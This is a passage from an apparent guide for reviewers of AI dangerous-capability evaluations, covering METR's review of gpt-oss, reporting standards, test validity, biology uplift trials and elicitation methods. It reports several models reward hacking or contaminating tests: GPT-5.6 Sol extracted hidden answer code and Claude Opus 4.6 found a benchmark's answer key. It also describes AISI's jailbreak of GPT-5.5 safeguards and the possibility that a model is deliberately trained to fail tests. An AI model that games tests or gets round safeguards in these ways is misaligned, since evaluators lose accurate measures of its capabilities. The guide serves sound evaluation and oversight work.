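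METR's high-urgency request for more robustness checks on ProtocolQA led OpenAI to fix an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated models' performance, and run all the models again. The overestimate mattered because OpenAI was using o3 as a baseline, and if o3's score was too high, a new model could look safer than it was. OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question, and reran o3 while blocking websites that might give away answers. It then built a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that don't appear online.

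METR also wanted OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on biology data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts. The training makes this score better evidence of the model's limits, because lack of practice is a less likely explanation.

Another request was for graphs showing how scores change when the model gets more computing power or more attempts. METR credits OpenAI with providing one, for a multiple-choice biology test. It shows that having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't help, but this is weak evidence about open-ended tasks like ProtocolQA. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues plot success against the number of attempts. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level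 challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code but would be easy to notice on a live system.

METR asked what OpenAI assumed about the computing, expertise and data available to attackers with few resources. OpenAI responded with the description of the attacker in its paper, and METR counted the item as implemented. But by most standards, an attacker with millions of dollars for computing has more than a few resources, and the model card defers estimates of future costs.

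METR requested refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning to distinguish refusals from lack of ability. OpenAI published scores for a version trained only to stop refusing, alongside scores for the original and the fully fine-tuned model. The comparison matters most on long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer.

The remaining high-urgency request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and the reasons behind them. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measured an error-detection skill that its other tests didn't, but otherwise described the decision as "a holistic process". METR asked again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. The model card gives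 one number, an indicative threshold of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which was the 80th percentile among 12 experts. It doesn't explain how many such thresholds a model would have to pass, or what happens when the tests disagree. METR suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, provided they showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations.

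OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High. The model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It failed every simulated network attack it attempted without hints. The review made these results more convincing, particularly in biology, where OpenAI had corrected one test, added another and trained the model on a known weakness.

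### Counting what the developer adopted

METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The most likely explanation is the item about criteria for High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR calls only partially addressed.

The model card's totals are also hard to match with METR's. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, 12 of them high-urgency, and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the high-urgency ones. Subtracting METR's figures would leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations, six of them high-urgency, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged some items or ranked them differently. A shared, numbered list would have prevented the confusion and let outsiders see what happened to each item.

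OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three high-urgency recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts at each step in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part of the cybersecurity testing and expected little gain elsewhere. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap. The third was to compare how far refusals limit closed and open models. OpenAI expected this to be uninformative because its closed models already answered most of the harmless stand-in questions. The reason for keeping ProtocolQA is convincing, but the reason for not using repeated attempts everywhere is weaker, because small gains in cybersecurity don't show that the method would fail in biology.

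### What the narrow scope left out

According to the model card, the reviewers' job was to "review and validate" the fine-tuning method, but METR describes its own work more modestly. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The fine-tuning experiments covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers included safeguards, which OpenAI later removed.

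Even on the thresholds, OpenAI asked METR only whether the justifications were clear and the evidence was properly elicited, not whether the thresholds were right. A developer could satisfy that request by clearly explaining a threshold that was far too high.

The scope also excluded anyone with more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's scenario. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining. Excluding such groups is a serious omission for an open-weight model, because its users can build on one another's work.

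The 14-day limit made it more likely that OpenAI would act on the advice before release, but it ruled out slower work, probably including any new laboratory study with human participants. Reviewers working under such a limit can keep a separate list of weaknesses that would take longer to fix, so that the developer can decide whether to delay the release or make a narrower claim.

### Which documents to request

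STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations, is a useful basis for a document request. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. STREAM is mainly for public reports, so it often requires only a summary or a single example. A reviewer bound by confidentiality can ask for the underlying records.

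| Document to request | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario and interpretation of scores | Who the attacker is, what help would matter, and which scores would indicate or rule out the capability |
| Full set of questions or tasks, or a random sample | Whether the test is relevant and hard enough, and whether published examples are typical |
| Answer keys, grading instructions and grader records | Whether graders were qualified and agreed with one another, and whether an automated grader matched human experts |
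| List of model versions and active safeguards | How the tested model differed from the released one, and how often it refused |
| Elicitation record | The prompts, tools, harness, fine-tuning data and limits on time or tokens |
| Scores from every run and test condition | How much results varied, how uncertain they are, and whether a better setup raised them |
| Records of the human comparison | Who took part, how the evaluators recruited them, and whether they faced the same test as the model |
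| Decision record | What would have changed the conclusion, when the developer fixed that rule, how long it had to interpret the results, and who disagreed |

The underlying records are worth requesting because published descriptions of the same result can conflict, as they do for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues give 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of individual experts, while the model card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score, with a median of 42%. These are different standards, and a reviewer with the individual scores could quickly find out which description is right.

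Reviewers should also ask for some things that STREAM doesn't require, starting with full transcripts. A log of all runs, including abandoned ones, makes selective reporting easier to spot. The developer's internal criticism is also valuable because it can quickly show reviewers what worried the developer's staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it received the unredacted report, unredacted sample data and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

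Some of this material could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them. Methodology reviewers can also serve as that party, since they may be the only outsiders who have seen the elicitation methods in full.

A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test, because McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to judge only reporting. They also warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe. The first version applies only to question sets and similar benchmarks, so reviewers of an uplift study would need further documents, such as records of how researchers assigned participants to groups.

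### What public reports leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. For most evaluations, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and then the group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to challenge the results. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting.

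Of the 23 criteria in the tally, at least one report partly or fully met 16. Individual evaluations met fewer. The account of ProtocolQA in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best evaluation in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and no evaluation in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of results that would have led to a different conclusion. Without this information, a reader judging a rule-out claim can't tell how difficult the test was, how hard the evaluators tried or whether any score would have counted as dangerous. For example, the Opus 4 report describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but shows none of them, so a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult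 procedure.

Other omissions changed how the scores looked. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

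The format of that virology test also affected the o3 report. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires the model to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But a reviewer might have noticed that two models of different ability had the same score and asked whether the test had reached its ceiling.

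Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of later reports with STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) measures how complete public reporting is across AI evaluations in general, but it relies on a community database with many gaps and uses its own criteria. Individual reports have improved in some respects. For the RNA task, for example, Anthropic disclosed the limits on Mythos 5.1's attempts and the human scores. But Mowshowitz had to ask what result would have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.2, the kind of information that Reed and colleagues had found missing from all three 2025 reports.

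## Checking that the test measures the danger

Once reviewers have the documents, they can ask whether the test is closely enough related to the harm. This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face a similar problem because they have to rely on proxy tasks.

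A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They argue that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim that it has general reasoning ability. They advise establishing exactly what the developer claims and what it tested, then checking whether the two match.

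Salaudeen and colleagues mainly worry about developers who read too much into high scores. A developer making a rule-out claim may instead read too much into a low score, so the task has to meet a different condition.

### What passing and failing can show

Suppose a model fails a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. To conclude that it couldn't help someone build a weapon, the developer has to assume that any model able to help would have found the errors. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that passing the task must be necessary for the harm. If the model passes, anyone who concludes that it is dangerous is assuming that passing is close to sufficient, so that the model or the attacker could manage everything else.

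| Conclusion | What it assumes about the task | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed, so it lacks the dangerous capability | Passing is necessary for the harm | A route to the harm that avoids the tested skill |
| The model passed, so it is dangerous | Passing is close to sufficient for the harm | A further step that neither the model nor the attacker can manage |

A task may be useful for showing that a model is safe but nearly useless for showing that it is dangerous, or the reverse. Anthropic's RNA design task, for example, could provide evidence of safety but hardly any of danger. Success in a simulation of a whole attack would be alarming, but failure would be weak evidence of safety, because the model might fail at one step that a human attacker could easily do for it.

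Necessity is usually a matter of degree, and it limits how low the miss rate can go. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 30% of the models capable of a harm would get there by a route that avoids the tested skill, and would fail the test. Suppose also that weak prompting makes the evaluators miss 10% of the rest. Then

miss rate = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%

Perfect prompting would reduce this only to 30%. To get below that, the evaluators would need a different task, or a second one that covers the other route.

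A reviewer can start by asking the developer which step of the threat scenario the task represents, and who would carry out that step if the model couldn't. The hardest step isn't always the one that holds attackers back. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a novice can learn manual laboratory techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. It also argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If so, a model's failure at expert troubleshooting is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker might not need that skill. Part of the paper's evidence is the large number of students who learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers and equipped laboratories, so this is weaker evidence about someone working alone.

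Next, a reviewer needs to find out whether someone could cause the harm without being able to pass the task. The test's designers are poorly placed to judge this because they have already settled on one route. The reviewer could give the scenario to specialists who haven't seen the test and ask how they would avoid the step that the task measures, perhaps by paying for a service, using other software or choosing a simpler method. If they find a workaround quickly, an attacker might find it too.

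A model may also score well on these tests without being dangerous. Code World Model, which was built for programming, scored about as well as human experts on two tests of practical biology, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Those scores don't show that it would help somebody in a laboratory as much as a virologist would, just as lower blood fats in the ANCHOR trial didn't show that the drug prevented heart attacks.

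### Stating and defending the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a test: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model must be able to do the proxy tasks to cause the harm, and that the evaluators have drawn out what the model can do. Developers rarely set out these assumptions in full, and Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require them to.

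Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind claims about future models. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one, such as basic programming before writing sophisticated malicious code. This works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough for someone to notice it and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify this at present.

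As with elicitation, they are more hopeful about misuse by people than about a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators could defend a proxy task if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. But a model acting on its own might reach the same end by a method that no human would use and that doesn't depend on the tested skill.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out anything that might give attackers ideas, and that outside experts assess them. If the justifications were inadequate, development would stop. That penalty is severe, given that Barnett and Thiergart say many of the assumptions can't be well justified today. But a reviewer can use the list without endorsing the penalty. Once an assumption is written down, a specialist can challenge it, and the developer can respond with evidence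 or a narrower claim.

Benchmark designers in general often neglect this check. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

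These figures involve a good deal of judgement. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also left out tests that companies had never submitted to a conference, probably including many dangerous capability evaluations. The review therefore describes common practice in the wider field, and a reviewer can't use it to judge how good a particular developer's tests are.

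Bean and colleagues also wrote a checklist, which advises evaluators to read the model's wrong answers and work out why it failed. This error analysis is especially useful for rule-out claims, because a low score supports such a claim when the model failed for lack of the target skill. If the model failed because it got the answer format wrong, the test has partly measured formatting.

### Biology, from written questions to the laboratory

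In biology, evaluators can test a model's answers, the plans that people write with its help, or what those people achieve in a laboratory. These three tests can give very different results.

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models give practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong, and ProtocolQA measures how well they repair faulty procedures. In both, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in technical language. A novice might not notice that anything was wrong. Published examples can also be tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks using raw experimental data, because benchmarks built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and unclear images.

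Planning trials involve people but no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, measured a 2.53-fold improvement with the model's help. More recently, the developer Reflection tested whether its model Beam gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the small trial couldn't capture laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The trial also tested a narrower claim than whether Beam is dangerous, since a model can be dangerous even if it adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers.

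*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did longer computing tasks, each under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

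AI help raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

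The only benchmark on which AI didn't help was a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper describing the method. They suspect that participants therefore only had to read the paper instead of searching for the right method, a step at which AI might have helped. They had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that AI doesn't help novices design viruses.

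### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

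The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The researchers registered the primary endpoint beforehand. Participants met it only if they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

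Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

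The AI group began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, without the usual safety classifiers. The group got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August. All of these models are now more than a year old, and developers have released several generations since.

The same models had done very well on written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the best model in the original Virology Capabilities Test results scored 43.8%, roughly twice as much as virologists answering in their own specialities. o3 scored about as well as that model. Zhang and colleagues' novices also used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their 3.4-fold gain in accuracy is above the top of the laboratory trial's confidence interval. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the gap is too large to ignore.

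Written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than a written description. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

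The other reading is that the trial understates the danger from newer models and more skilled users. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The reanalysis focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before assembling them. A model could in principle make that choice from the sequences alone.

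In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. This seemed to show that hands-on work was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people who had a chance of succeeding was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

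The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work than the others, so 41% is probably too optimistic for the whole group. But the reanalysis shows that bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. We won't know whether better advice would get more novices through the whole process until someone repeats the trial with newer models.

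High scores on written questions don't show that a novice could do the work, and a developer shouldn't present them as if they did. But the laboratory trial is weak evidence for ruling out danger from a current model. It tested old models with participants who had four hours of training in using AI, and it couldn't exclude a large effect even from those models. A reviewer should be especially wary if a developer argues that high benchmark scores don't matter because novices lack hands-on skill. In the trial, more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it takes hands-on skill.

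### Faults that distort the score

A well-chosen task can still give a misleading score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes several common faults and recommends that evaluators check for them in samples of the model's work during every assessment.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the questions or answers in training, or can find them during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, then found and used the answer key. Human participants can find test material too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants came across questions from one benchmark online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Contamination usually makes a model look more capable, but it can still make a rule-out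 claim misleading if it inflates the baseline the model is compared with, such as o3's score in the gpt-oss evaluation.

Broken tasks and unfair scoring are more of a threat to rule-out claims because they usually lower scores. A task may have a missing file or an unreliable tool, or the scoring may require a detail that wasn't in the instructions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add that an AI agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks in which people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill under test. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It succeeded, needing help only once, when it forgot where it had stored some login details.

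Such a test comes closer to real conditions, and reading the agent's records shows why the agent struggled. But evaluators usually run such a test only once or a few times, and their help can make it hard to tell what the agent achieved alone.

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. It has badly disrupted METR's estimates of time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation runs each task six times, flags suspicious attempts with software and by hand, and has several people check them. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, it fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers excluded successes the model had gained by exploiting the tests.

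The problem was worse with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

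METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable when the aim is to report what a model has demonstrated, but it isn't the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. The evaluators should close the loophole and run the task again, or at least publish the result under each scoring rule. In a cybersecurity evaluation, they should also look at how the model cheated, because breaking into the scoring system may require the skill they are worried about.

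METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be sound, but a reviewer would have to examine this evidence, because the time-horizon test could no longer support it.

### Signs of a failed check

The clearest warning sign is a developer who can't explain how a model's failure at the task would stop an attacker. Another is a developer who treats low scores as reassuring but dismisses high ones as unrealistic. In that case the test can't change the decision, and the reviewer should ask what other evidence could.

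Some problems with a test show up in its scores. For example, a strong model may do no better than a weak one, or qualified people may fail with the same tools. If a small change in wording or answer format changes the score a lot, that suggests the model is struggling partly with how the task is presented.

A reviewer should be worried if the records of individual attempts show that most failures come from crashed tools, misread instructions or rejected answers that a specialist would accept. In an uplift study, the equivalent warning sign is a participant whose notebook shows that they failed a step the researchers marked as successful.

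None of these signs means the model is dangerous. The developer can fix or replace the task, or narrow its claim to what the test supports, for example that the model did badly at correcting published laboratory procedures.

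## Checking how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the capability

Weak elicitation can make a model fail even a well-chosen task. A reviewer therefore has to find out how much elicitation the evaluators did and whether they had a good reason to stop.

### Matching the setup to the claim

How much elicitation a test needs depends on what the developer wants to show. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published in May 2026, distinguishes claims about a model's strongest performance, how systems compare, and how well safeguards hold up.

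To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators need to measure a model's strongest performance, so OpenAI wants them to use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, and to explain why that setup is realistic. When comparing models, evaluators should instead keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, so that any difference in scores comes from the models. METR does this when it estimates time horizons, using one set of tasks and a few standard harnesses.

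To test safeguards, evaluators leave them on and attack them as hard as the relevant attacker could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a jailbreak, a prompting method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak in place throughout a long task.

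Reviewers should watch for scores from one kind of test being used to support another kind of claim. A standard harness is fair for comparing models, but it may lack a feature that one of them needs, so a low score in a comparison is weak evidence for a rule-out claim. A low score with the safeguards on is even weaker evidence, because the model may have refused.

### What can change a score

Evaluators usually begin by removing refusals. They can use a helpful-only model or switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before testing them on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Both models broke in on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

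Counting the refusals on each task shows whether the evaluators succeeded in removing them. The count should include behaviour that doesn't look like a refusal. METR's March 2024 guidelines on elicitation give the examples of a model wrongly stating that it can't use the internet, and of a model doing part of a task and suggesting that somebody else finish it. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss the half-finished task.

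The prompts, tools and harness matter most on long tasks. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness uses compaction, which keeps the important details of earlier work when the record grows too long for the model to handle. METR's minimum for an agent is a chance to reason before acting, a command line, and some way of managing long tasks. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, because many users will run them that way. This is a sensible minimum, but a skilled attacker may build something better, as AISI did.

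The evaluators' records should include the setups they rejected, with the score for each. METR recommends running several setups and reporting the best, or explaining why the chosen one was likely to be the strongest. The transcripts also matter because they can reveal bugs. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on a lot of software, so bugs can occur in many places. METR gives the example of a bug that cuts off part of the instructions, causing the model to fail because it didn't receive the full task.

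Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. If the model's average success rate is 2%, it might solve each task in about 2% of attempts, in which case more attempts would raise pass@k. But it might also always solve one task in fifty and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing. The reviewer therefore needs the result of every attempt at every task.

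OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt cost $20 and 2% of attempts succeeded, a success would cost $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford. They would also need to recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can quickly see whether an attack has worked, but someone with 100 different laboratory procedures would have to try them out.

A larger computing budget allows more attempts or one longer attempt, in which the model has time to explore and fix its mistakes. OpenAI cites an AISI test on a simulated network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

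AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, describes similar gains on other tests. Models could solve about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite only with at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On two software engineering benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that many evaluations still report scores at a single restrictive budget.

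A small token budget hurts performance most on the longest tasks. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model it tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Reviewers can use this pattern as a rough check on a developer's budget, though AISI has confirmed it only for software and hacking tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot.

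Newer models also gain more from extra compute than older ones. When AISI raised the budget for hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. A developer that uses the same budget for every model may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Extra compute doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. To see whether a budget was large enough, a reviewer needs scores at several budgets and the number of attempts that ended because the model ran out of tokens.

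Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself. It is clearly relevant when attackers can do it too, as with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models or a stolen model. METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, even for a model that attackers can't fine-tune, because nobody can be sure what clever prompting will eventually achieve. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a developer to cheat by training a model to fail a test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying skill, since further training might restore its performance.

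The records should describe the training data and show scores before and after training. If the score rose on practice tasks but not on the final test, the model may have learned only those tasks. METR suggests also testing a version with less of this training, in case the extra training made the model worse at everything else.

### When to stop

Evaluators can always try one more prompt, so they need a rule for stopping. METR's guidelines provide part of one. Evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks, reading the failures and fixing what they can. METR sorts failures into three types:

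| Type of failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a tool crashes | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then accept it in the final test |
| Tradeoff: a fix would help here but might hurt elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it everywhere, or treat it as real after a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks |

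Evaluators can stop practicing once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important. If a spurious failure occurs in the final test, they can fix it and run the task again, let the model continue from where it went wrong, or count the attempt as a success.

METR wants a written explanation of every failure in the final test, so that a reviewer can compare it with the transcript. Some cases will be arguable, and a developer hoping for a low score has a reason to call a failure real. A reviewer could label a sample of failures without seeing the developer's labels and then compare the two sets. METR also treats it as a sign of gaming if the overall score falls substantially after evaluators exclude or repeat attempts.

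METR described its guidelines as informed guesses. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three types of failure behave as it expected. Some later work addresses similar questions, including a protocol for elicitation experiments that AISI published in 2025 and OpenAI's playbook, which covers refusals and broken tasks without using METR's categories. AISI's experiments with computing budgets also measure how the score changes with effort, which METR's rule does not.

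The reviewer can combine the two approaches by asking for a graph of score against effort and an explanation of the remaining failures. If the score has stopped rising by the time the effort matches what the attacker could manage, and the remaining failures are real, the evaluators have good reason to stop. If the score is still rising, both AISI and OpenAI would call the result a lower bound. METR (2026) likewise considers a plain score adequate when extra spending barely changes it, but not when extra spending brings large gains.

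In an invented example, a developer says it will treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least 25 of 50 hacking tasks. The attacker in its scenario could spend $2,000 on each task, which buys 400 million tokens at $5 per million. The developer tests the model with up to 10 million tokens per task and reports that it solved 15. A reviewer reads the 35 failures and finds that the model refused 6 tasks and that a tool crashed in 4 others. The developer fixes both problems, repeats the tests and adds a larger budget.

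| Tokens per task | Cost per task | Solved before fixes | Solved after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 million | $50 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 million | $500 | Not tested | 24 |

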